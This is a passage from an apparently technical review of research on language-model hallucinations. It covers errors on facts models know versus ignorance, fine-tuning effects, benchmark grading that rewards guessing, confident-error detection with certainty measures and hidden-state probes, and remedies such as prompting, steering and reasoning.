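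But the profiles may have helped in another way, by drawing attention to awards and so to the word "never". Thinking cut Claude's errors from 23.9 to 6.2 percent, but this result is also ambiguous, because thinking gives a model more room both to recall facts and to reason with them. To separate the two, researchers could have the model write down what it knows about each scientist before choosing. If it wrote that Einstein won the prize and still picked him, the error would be in its reasoning.

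The other part of TrapQA shows that shortcuts can mislead models even when they don't need to recall anything obscure. In its 500 everyday questions, like the one about the car wash, the prompt contains the detail that determines the answer. Gemini got 3.6 percent wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4 percent. The models failed to use the prompt, so these errors are not known-fact hallucinations, but they make it plausible that some of the errors about scientists were failures of reasoning too.

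Hu and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they could not check that the shortcuts were more common there. In their own results, all eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude's error rate with low thinking was 17 percent in those cases and 34 percent in the others. This counts against the simplest form of the theory, because models that favoured whatever they had seen most should make more errors when the wrong scientist is more famous.

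The team concludes that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role, rather than a general preference for famous names. Models also know more about famous people, which makes a famous wrong candidate easier to rule out, so fame could be both increasing the pull of the wrong answer and helping the model reject it.

### Training on new facts

Developers often train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. If the examples contain facts the model did not know, it can start to make mistakes about facts it learned earlier.

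Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it fail on questions about facts it does know. Using the four knowledge categories they had defined for PaLM 2-S, they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. After training on Unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6 percent of HighlyKnown test questions correctly when they stopped at the point where it performed best, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. Training on HighlyKnown facts for just as long barely lowered accuracy, from 98.7 to 98.4 percent.

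The model learned the new facts slowly, and the damage grew as it learned them. A simple equation fits the results closely:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is the percentage correct on the whole test set, $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that type that the model has learned to answer. Learning a set of entirely unknown facts therefore lowers accuracy by about eight points. Learning where places are located even made the model less accurate about who founded companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in its existing knowledge.

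Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to control what the model knew. They gave each of 3,000 people a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown. They set aside 1,000 of the known people for testing and fine-tuned the model to answer questions about the remaining known people. In each of four other versions, they replaced the examples for one attribute with examples about unknown people.

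| Attribute | Accuracy after training on known people | Accuracy after training on unknown people for that attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on each attribute fell by half or more, while accuracy on the other attributes fell much less. A 32-billion-parameter model lost an average of 74 percent of its original accuracy, although its training settings were different. Mixing in known examples of the same attribute considerably reduced the loss.

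Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a correct answer beforehand doesn't prove that the model still stores the fact afterwards. Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that much of this knowledge survives. They trained a model first on unknown people and then on known people, who made up the last fifth of the data. The model was nearly as accurate on the test group as one trained only on known people, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples in shuffled order. No fine-tuning example mentioned the people in the test group, so the final examples could not have retaught their birth years, which must have been in the weights all along.

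A likely cause is that, after training on unknown people, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it produced the answer. Recall normally depends on information gathered at the name. When the researchers trained the model while holding the outputs of its attention modules nearly constant, it lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations. They first repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points when the training set included unknown facts, and held steady when it did not.

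They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Teaching the model a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. With 10,000 places, the team also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by random characters, and the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar to real ones.

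Their explanation treats the model's memory as a set of links between a representation of each subject, $k$, and an answer. Training on a new fact with subject $k_{\text{new}}$ changes the score of an answer $y$ for an old subject $k_{\text{old}}$ by approximately

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\, c_y\, \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $c_y$ is how strongly the step promotes that answer, and the last term measures how similar the two subjects' representations are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents Bergadena in a similar way to real cities. Training on a random identifier instead has a smaller effect, because its representation is less similar to Milan's.

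A general habit of answering without basis would not explain this difference, since the model learned equally many unknown facts in both cases. The habit could still contribute if the model learned to guess about anything that looks like a city and treated the identifiers as a separate category. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors may come from damaged recall rather than lost facts, which fits the recovery that Dang and colleagues observed.

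### Facts tied to the form in which the model learned them

In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, a model could state the capitals of invented countries in one format but not in another. This is the clearest evidence that a model's ability to state a fact can depend on the format. In a related case, the reversal curse, it depends on the order of the names.

Dang and colleagues add indirect evidence. They fine-tuned models on reasoning questions about unknown people, then measured how much this harmed the models' answers to variants of those questions. For example, an original question asks whether a person's birth year is odd. One variant keeps similar wording but changes the meaning, asking whether the year is even, and another keeps the meaning but changes the wording, asking whether the year of birth can "be classified under the category of odd values".

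| Test question, compared with the training question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical form | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

The variants in each set require the same stored fact, such as a birth year, but the damage depended mostly on the wording. If training had erased the birth years, the damage should have been about equal across variants. Training seems instead to have disrupted how the model gets from certain wordings to the fact. This evidence concerns how recall breaks down, not how the model first learned the fact.

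Both studies used invented facts and mostly small models. In ordinary training text, a well-known fact appears in many forms, which should help a model recall it from a new form. Dependence on form is therefore more likely to affect facts that appear only a few times in the training data, which may help explain why models have more trouble recalling rare facts they have stored.

### Rewards for guessing

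Kalai and colleagues, whose paper includes the unknown birthday example, offer the best-known account of why training produces hallucinations. One part covers pretraining, and the other covers the tests that developers use afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues first compare writing a true statement with judging whether a statement is true. A model that writes only true statements could also be used as a judge, by treating statements to which it assigns high probability as true. Writing is therefore at least as hard as judging, and they show that the rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate of misjudgements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't judge whether a birthday is correct if it has never seen it.

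The team derives a lower limit on errors for facts like these from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because a sample with many items that occur only once has probably missed many others entirely. The limit applies to models whose probabilities match how often they are right, which is typical after pretraining.

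The second part explains why models don't learn to say "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined graded answers this way. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and admitting uncertainty scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will get models that guess.

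The team suggests stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

Right-or-wrong grading explains well why a model answers when it lacks the knowledge, but not why it would miss an answer it has. Such grading already rewards a model for recalling what it knows. On the Greenland question, "polar bear" earns a point, while "Arctic fox" and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues also note that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear often in their training data.

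Kim and colleagues found that inviting models to admit uncertainty reduced confabulations but hardly affected semantic illusions, which fits this division. Rewards for guessing can still make a recall failure worse, because when a particular wording leaves a model unsure of a fact it has stored, the model may give a confident wrong answer when it could have said "I don't know."

The theory allows for some errors on known facts. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error, including models that are poorly suited to a task and prompts that differ greatly from the training data. If a model knows a fact in one format but misses it in an unfamiliar one, either cause could explain the error. But the paper's examples of these causes are counting letters and a trick question about the weight of feathers and lead, and it does not analyse how a model might fail to recall a stored fact.

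## Can these errors be told from ignorance and from correct answers?

Most detectors only try to flag answers that are probably wrong. A detector could also identify whether a wrong answer came from ignorance or from a failure to use a stored fact.

The tests researchers use to label errors all compare the model's answers with a known correct one, so they are little help to an ordinary user. Rewording the Greenland question might produce both "polar bear" and "Arctic fox", but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which to believe. Detectors therefore rely on other signs, mainly how certain the model seems and what its hidden states contain.

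### How researchers measure certainty

The simplest measure of a model's certainty is the probability of its answer's first token. Another is the gap between the two most probable tokens. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 show almost no preference, while 0.45 and 0.02 show a clear one. Both measures can be misleadingly low when the probability is split between two spellings of one answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral.

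Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Simhi and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used a small language model to decide which ones matched. For a prompt $x$ and $C$ groups of answers $c_1, \dots, c_C$, they calculated

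$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p(c_i \mid x)$$

A low score means high certainty. If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the score is 0. Two equally likely groups give a score of 0.69, and ten give 2.3.

Researchers expected these measures to reveal hallucinations because a model's answers are likely to vary when it lacks a fact. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar and colleagues designed their semantic entropy detector for arbitrary errors like these. Errors on known facts may be less arbitrary, because a model could give the same wrong answer every time if a misleading association outweighs the stored fact.

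### Certain errors on known facts

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* looked for these confident errors, which it calls CHOKE. An answer had to meet three conditions:

- The model had answered the question correctly six times out of six under the neutral prompt.
- It gave a wrong answer, with greedy decoding, under an altered prompt.
- Its certainty in the wrong answer was above a cut-off.

The two altered prompts were the story about Alice and Bob's test and a child's request for help with a school project. The team tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus Gemma-2-27B, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

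They chose the cut-off $T^*$ that best separated wrong answers $H_i$ from correct answers $F_j$, where $S$ is the certainty score:

$$T^* = \underset{t}{\arg\min}\left(\sum_i \mathbf{1}[S(H_i) > t] + \sum_j \mathbf{1}[S(F_j) < t]\right)$$

The cut-off for certainty minimises the number of certain errors plus the number of uncertain correct answers. The team set it using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. Correct answers are much more common in practice, so using the natural mix would have lowered the cut-off and made more errors count as certain.

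Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors on known facts had a certainty above the cut-off. For the Mistral base model on TriviaQA with the child's prompt, about 20 percent had a first-token probability above 0.5. That model made 691 errors on roughly 19,600 questions it knew, so it was certain and wrong on about 0.7 percent of them. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more certain.

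"Certain" is relative here, as one of the paper's examples has a first-token probability of only 0.31. Any imperfect measure will also leave some errors above its best cut-off, so the 10 to 40 percent partly reflects how often certainty fails to detect errors. The instruction-tuned models provide stronger examples. Mistral's instruction-tuned model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* with a probability of 0.99, although it had answered "Scholastic Inc" under the neutral prompt.

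Some of the "certain errors" may be correct answers that were graded as wrong. Two of the six examples the paper prints are defensible. Gemma's instruction-tuned version answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer was June Lockhart, who played her in the original series, but Parker played her in the 2018 remake. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, the Gemma base model answered "species richness", which is more precise than the reference answer, "biodiversity". A model is likely to be certain of a correct answer, so grading mistakes like these will tend to be more common among the "certain errors". The team had already removed 10 to 45 percent of the apparent errors with filters for synonyms and similar wording, but such filters can't detect a second correct answer.

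### Are certain errors just noise?

Simhi and colleagues tested whether high-certainty errors are random by checking how often the two prompts produced them on the same questions. They divided the number of questions with a high-certainty error under both prompts by the number with one under either. When they measured certainty by first-token probability, this overlap was 18 to 36 percent, compared with 3 to 13 percent for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

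That comparison makes high-certainty errors look more distinctive than they are, because any stable property of the questions would produce more overlap than random choice. The paper's appendix has a better control, which compares high-certainty errors with the least certain ones.

| Models | Overlap of the most certain errors | Overlap of the least certain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 21–35% | 18–29% |
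| Instruction-tuned | 18–36% | 10–19% |

In the base models, the least certain errors were nearly as consistent as the most certain ones. In the instruction-tuned models, the most certain errors recurred roughly twice as often as the least certain ones. The most certain errors are therefore repeatable, but there is good evidence that they are more repeatable than other errors only in the instruction-tuned models.

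The certain errors also began with shorter tokens, which the team couldn't explain. A short token can start many answers, and its probability includes all of theirs, so the model could look more certain of one answer than it is. But the pattern also appeared with semantic entropy, which doesn't depend on the first token alone.

### Dividing errors by knowledge and certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues combined certainty with their labels for known-fact errors (HK+) and ignorance (HK−) to define four kinds of hallucination.

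| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **HK+** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **HK−** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

CHOKE is now called certainty misalignment. The team measured it with 56 everyday prompts in seven groups. Between 9 and 43 percent of HK+ errors were made with certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty measure. The table gives the results for Mistral.

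| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Tuned, TriviaQA | Tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

These percentages are shares of the errors on known facts, and such errors are uncommon. Under everyday prompts, the Mistral base model wrongly answered about 5 percent of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 9 percent of the Natural Questions it knew. Measured by first-token probability, it was therefore both certain and wrong on roughly 0.9 percent of the known TriviaQA questions and 3.6 percent of the known Natural Questions.

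The team concludes that instruction tuning makes certainty less reliable for detecting errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's had at least 0.9. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore miss many more of the tuned model's errors. But the table uses a separate cut-off for each model, and by two of the three measures, the share of high-certainty errors on Natural Questions fell after tuning. Much of the problem is that tuning raises the probabilities, and a new cut-off can partly correct for that.

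*HACK* reports no comparable share for HK− errors, so its results don't show how likely a model is to know the right answer when it gives a wrong one with certainty.

### The CM-Score

A detector can have a good average score and still miss most of the confident errors. Simhi and colleagues propose the CM-Score to expose this. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of certain HK+ errors and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of errors that a method successfully handles, for example by withholding the answer:

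$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|\mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

The strict version includes only errors that all three measures rate as certain, and the flexible version includes errors that at least one does. A score of 1 means the method handled every such error.

Prompting the model to reflect or be truthful scored lowest, followed by methods that withhold uncertain answers. Probes on hidden states did better. The best method, a probe trained on data in which the share of errors made with certainty was raised to 65 percent, scored 1 to 5 percent higher than the other methods.

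The certainty methods score low partly because the test selects errors on which the model is certain, while these methods look for answers on which it is uncertain. The good results for probes are more informative, because they suggest that hidden states contain signs of an error that certainty measures miss. A high CM-Score alone doesn't show that a method can tell errors from correct answers, since a method that withheld every answer would score 1. The team also reported how often each method accepted correct answers.

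### Detectors that read hidden states

In a 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues attempted the harder task of identifying the kind of error. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token of each answer. They used up to 1,000 examples each of correct answers, HK+ errors and HK− errors, and kept 30 percent for testing.

With three categories, guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The classifier was right about 50 percent of the time in the three milder settings and 60 to 70 percent in the Snowballing setting, where the prompt contains wrong answers. When it only had to separate HK+ from HK− errors, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The classifier reached close to 80 percent in some Snowballing tests and scored lower, but still above chance, in the other settings.

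This is well short of what a practical system would need to decide between searching the web and asking the model again. The classifier may also be recognising obscure questions, which are more common among HK− errors, instead of detecting whether the answer is stored. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states often predicted errors equally well, which makes this a serious possibility. Repeating the test on HK+ and HK− questions about equally well-known subjects would help rule it out.

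How well a detector tells known-fact errors from correct answers seems to depend on its training data. Researchers often train detectors on generic examples, which pair each question with a correct answer and an invented wrong one. Simhi and colleagues compared such a detector with one trained on the tested model's own HK+ errors and correct answers. The model-specific detector was always more accurate, as might be expected given that different models fail on different questions.

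A model-specific detector could also predict many HK+ errors from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. Generic detectors did no better than chance, but they were trained on hidden states from the end of an answer, so the comparison was uneven. A model-specific detector trained at the end of the answer also performed weakly, reaching 60 to 70 percent in some layers on TriviaQA and doing poorly on Natural Questions.

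The prompt used to produce the errors matters less. In *HACK*, probes for Llama trained on one kind of prompt and tested on another were within 5 percent of the accuracy of probes trained on the kind being tested. Errors on known facts therefore seem to look similar in the model's internal states whether the prompt demands truthfulness or tells the story about Alice and Bob, even though the two prompts often cause errors on different questions.

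Jiang and colleagues reported the highest accuracy on known facts. In their matched-query study, they trained a classifier on how the output token's probability changes from layer to layer, and it detected incorrect outputs with 88 percent success. But many of the incorrect outputs were non-answers such as "not clear", which are easy to tell from an answer like "mathematics" without looking inside the model. The rate would therefore probably be lower for confident wrong names.

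Some newer detectors leave known-fact errors out of an important part of their training. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, looked for neurons in the MLP modules whose activity at the end of the prompt predicts a hallucination. They chose the neurons using CounterFact facts with several prompts each, but excluded any fact for which the model gave both truthful and hallucinated answers. Those are the facts on which matched queries reveal known-fact errors.

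On the remaining examples, the detector had an AUROC of 0.825 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. This score measures how well the detector separates facts the model got right from facts it never got right, so it can't be compared with Jiang and colleagues' 88 percent. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also found that large sets of randomly chosen neurons worked about as well as selected ones, so the signal is probably spread widely through the model.

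### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues tested detectors separately on associated errors, which depend strongly on the subject's name, and unassociated errors, which don't. The questions were about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each kind of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, then tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B. The last row comes from a smaller test in which they compared five sampled answers to each question.

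| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

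The detectors caught unassociated errors well, but the answer's probability identified associated errors no better than chance. The best detector for Mistral showed a similar gap, scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

Page views alone reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, although they contain no information about the model's internals. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from detecting that a person is obscure. This doesn't help separate associated errors from correct answers, because both mostly concern famous people.

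The team selected associated errors for their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so a detector that looks for weak attention was bound to perform poorly on them. The poor results for page views and answer probability are stronger evidence that these errors are hard to detect, because the team didn't use either measure to sort the errors.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 would be hard to use. At one cut-off, a detector caught 60 percent of associated errors and flagged 32 percent of correct answers. Among 100 of Llama's answers about the most famous subjects, 52 are correct and 14 are associated errors. At those rates, the detector would catch about 8 of the 14 errors and flag about 17 of the 52 correct answers.

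Mixing both kinds of error in the training data lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8, and associated errors were still harder to detect. A single average for "hallucinations" would hide this difference, so Cheang and colleagues recommend a separate score for each kind of error.

### What existing detectors catch

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of them estimate the model's uncertainty. The table gives their average results on the three kinds of failure, first with labels from instructions that ask only for an answer, then from instructions that also allow "I don't know".

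| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, answers only | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, answers only | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |

Detectors gave the highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty and missed them least often, although Kim and colleagues don't count such answers as hallucinations. They warn that a detector can look effective by flagging these answers. Of the 24 first authors on hallucination papers who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should separate expressed uncertainty from hallucination, but only four said their own work had done so.

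The labels make this finding less clear than it seems. The model may have expressed doubt only under another test condition, while the detectors evaluated a confident wrong answer to the original question. In those cases, flagging the answer was correct.

The labels also explain why the detectors missed half of the confabulations once "I don't know" was allowed. The detectors received the same inputs as before, but the team sorted the questions differently. The easier cases no longer counted as confabulations, which left only errors that the model repeated even when it could decline to answer.

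Those persistent errors are hard to detect but rare. They make up 4 percent of all failures, while semantic illusions make up 64 percent. At the miss rates in the table, the detectors would miss confabulations equal to about 2 percent of all failures and semantic illusions equal to about 23 percent. Most of the hallucinations they missed were therefore errors on questions the model could answer correctly in another form.

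The seven methods also differed greatly. They missed an average of 50.4 percent of persistent confabulations, but the standard deviation was 33.5 percentage points, so the average describes few of them well.

Methods based on how the model words its uncertainty were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such wording. Methods that read internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions. There were only two methods of the first kind and four of the second, so the pattern needs more testing.

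### Why the studies disagree

Cheang and colleagues found that the hardest errors to detect are associated errors, which draw on what the model has learned about the subject. Kim and colleagues found that the hardest are confabulations, which no rewording corrects. The two groups sort errors by different tests. Their findings appear to contradict each other if we equate associated errors with errors about facts the model knows, and unassociated errors with ignorance.

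| Study | Hardest errors to detect | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | Associated errors | Blocking attention to the subject changes the prediction strongly |
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulations, once "I don't know" is allowed | No test condition draws a correct answer or an admission of doubt |
| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | Certain HK+ errors | Six correct answers, then a wrong one with certainty above a cut-off |

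Suppose a model has learned which city a singer made her career in but not where she was born, and it always gives that city as her birthplace. Cheang and colleagues would probably call this an associated error, because the answer depends on her name. Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation, because no rewording of the question produces her real birthplace. Both studies would then predict that the error is hard to detect. Simhi and colleagues would label it HK− and leave it out of the CM-Score.

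Cheang and colleagues would call a wild guess about an unknown person unassociated, and could detect it fairly easily. Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation if the model had to answer. If the model could say "I don't know", they would often put the question in the uncertainty group instead. The remaining confabulations would then mostly be errors based on a strong association, which would explain why confabulations became harder to detect only after the model was given that option.

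Nobody has checked this explanation directly. Researchers could block attention to the subject in Kim and colleagues' persistent confabulations and count how many qualify as associated errors. They could also test whether detectors do equally badly on the associated errors that rewording corrects and on those it doesn't. If they do, errors would be hard to detect because of the strength of the wrong association, whether or not the model has also stored the right answer.

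## Which remedies work for which kind of error?

In principle, a model can correct a known-fact hallucination using knowledge it already has, while an error of ignorance requires outside information or a refusal to answer. Researchers have tested this with several remedies, and each corrected a larger share of known-fact hallucinations than of errors of ignorance. However, some of the difference comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. A remedy that works in an experiment also may not help a user who can't tell which answer is right.

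### Adding an instruction

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Simhi and colleagues (2024) tested this on 500 errors of each kind, instructing the model to answer factually and precisely regardless of any problems in the text. The table shows the range of results across three models and two question sets.

| Setting that produced the error | HK+ errors corrected | HK− errors corrected |
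|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 17–34% | 2% |
| Persona | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Alice-Bob | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Snowballing | 9–51% | 1–3% |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that prompting can correct only errors on known facts. But their selection of questions makes it almost certain that prompting will correct more errors on known facts (HK+) than errors of ignorance (HK−). The models had answered every HK+ question correctly in all six attempts before a change of prompt made them fail, so another change gives them a new attempt at a question they usually get right. They had failed all six attempts at every HK− question, so a new attempt will usually fail too. Even adding a meaningless sentence to the prompt should therefore produce this difference.

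The content of the instruction seems to have mattered little. Prompts in the Truthful setting already included a nearly identical request for factual accuracy, yet repeating it corrected 17 to 34 percent of the errors. The researchers also report that other wordings worked just as well.

Their later figures give a rough idea of how many errors any change of prompt would correct. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that a model's errors in two different settings had an overlap $J$ of 0.29 to 0.47. If both settings produce equally many errors, the share of one setting's errors that disappear in the other is

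$$1 - \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

which comes to between 36 and 55 percent. None of these settings was meant to correct anything, and outside the Snowballing setting the added instruction did no better. The comparison is loose, because the settings may also have differed in their worked example.

The instruction is most likely to have helped through its meaning in the snowballing setting, where it could lead a model to disregard the wrong answers in the prompt. It corrected about half of Mistral's errors there, but only 9 to 15 percent of Gemma's.

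A proper control would add a neutral sentence of similar length and count how many errors it corrects. The researchers would also need to count the correct answers that the instruction turns into errors. Under the Truthful setting, Llama made about 840 errors on the 15,829 TriviaQA questions it knew, and the instruction would correct about 160 of them. If it also made 1.1 percent of the correct answers wrong, there would be no net gain.

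### Steering as a remedy and as a test

Steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's hidden states. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues built their steering vectors from the model's own answers. They recorded the activity of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, at the last token of each answer. They averaged the activity over correct answers ($F_v$) and over hallucinated ones ($H_v$), then added the difference to the activity $E_v$ while the model answered new questions:

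$$E_v' = E_v + \alpha\,(F_v - H_v)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The team used $\alpha = 5$ and steered only the 48 heads whose activity best separated correct answers from wrong ones. In a trial with Llama, this choice did the least damage to correct answers. Steering the full hidden state after a layer left the model unable to answer any test question correctly.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of HK+ errors (made despite knowing the answer) and 5 to 7 percent of HK− errors (made from ignorance). On Natural Questions, it corrected 7 to 23 percent of HK+ errors and 2 to 7 percent of HK− errors. The gap was narrowest for Gemma in the Alice-Bob setting on Natural Questions, where steering corrected 7.3 percent of HK+ errors and 4.9 percent of HK− errors.

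Simhi and colleagues use this difference to validate their labels. The model receives the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain "polar bear" or any other particular answer. If steering changes "Arctic fox" to "polar bear", the name must have come from the model's weights. Steering should therefore correct HK+ errors but not HK− errors, which is roughly what happened.

Successful steering supports the argument better than failed steering does. Steering left more than three quarters of the HK+ errors uncorrected, although the model had given the right answer to each of those questions six times. Because steering so often fails even when the model has the fact, its failure on HK− questions is weak evidence that the model lacks those facts. The few percent of HK− errors that steering did correct suggest either lucky guesses or stored facts that the six-answer test had missed.

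The team also built separate vectors for the two groups. The HK+ vector contrasts right and wrong answers to questions the model knows. The HK− vector contrasts answers to known questions with answers to unknown ones, so it may mostly reflect how familiar the subject is and might be worse at recovering facts even when they are stored. Applying the HK+ vector to both groups would be a fairer comparison, and testing a random vector of the same length would show how many HK+ errors an arbitrary disturbance corrects.

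This kind of steering would do more harm than good if a developer applied it to every answer. With everyday prompts, Llama made about 745 errors on the 7,038 Natural Questions it knew. Steering corrected 19 percent of such errors but turned almost 7 percent of correct answers wrong. At those rates, it would correct about 140 answers and make about 420 wrong. The same calculation gives a net loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and setting. These losses don't undermine steering as a test of the labels, and a developer with a good detector could steer only the answers that are probably wrong.

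### Thinking before answering

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model can complete it in its original Wikipedia passage. They tested whether thinking recovers encoded facts that the model cannot recall directly. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of these facts, compared with 5 to 20 percent of facts that the model had not encoded. The table gives results for six models, calculated from the paper's figures.

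| Model | Source of thinking | Recovered: encoded but not recalled directly | Recovered: not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Training | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Training | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | Training | 50% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Training | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma3-27B | Prompt | 21% | 2% |

For the strongest models, the last column is based on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. Thinking also stopped the models from recalling some facts that they had recalled without it, so their net gain was slightly smaller than these rates suggest.

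Calderon and colleagues used the eight answers they had collected to each question to test whether thinking raises accuracy only by making a model's answers more varied, which gives it more chances to hit the right one. More variety should increase the number of questions with at least one correct answer, but not the number answered correctly nearly every time. Both numbers rose in most of the models trained to think. In the three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to think, more questions had at least one correct answer, but fewer were answered correctly nearly every time. Prompting a model to reason may therefore help less than training it to, although the two groups of models also differ in size and data.

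It is harder to tell whether a thinking model recalls the fact or infers it. For example, a model asked where Oasis played its first gig might remember the Boardwalk after writing down what it knows about the band's early days. Or it might guess the Boardwalk because Oasis formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands.

Calderon and colleagues favour recall over inference as the explanation because thinking mainly helps with encoded facts and because none of their questions requires several steps of reasoning. Neither point rules out inference. As they acknowledge, a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. A model can also use several steps of reasoning to answer a question that doesn't require them.

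The results for rare facts are also consistent with both recall and inference. Thinking improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. The larger gain on rare facts seems to favor recall, because a model that inferred its answers should benefit less on subjects it knows less about. But without thinking, the model had missed many more of the rare facts. Thinking recovered about 55 percent of the missed rare facts and 73 percent of the missed popular ones. This fits inference, but it also fits recall if popular facts are more firmly stored.

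Results on reverse questions suggest a third route, which combines recall with search. If asked which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed, a thinking model could list Scottish bands of the period and recall each one's bassist until it found Paterson. It would then need to recall the fact only in the direction it had learned, from band to bassist. Thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, which fits this explanation.

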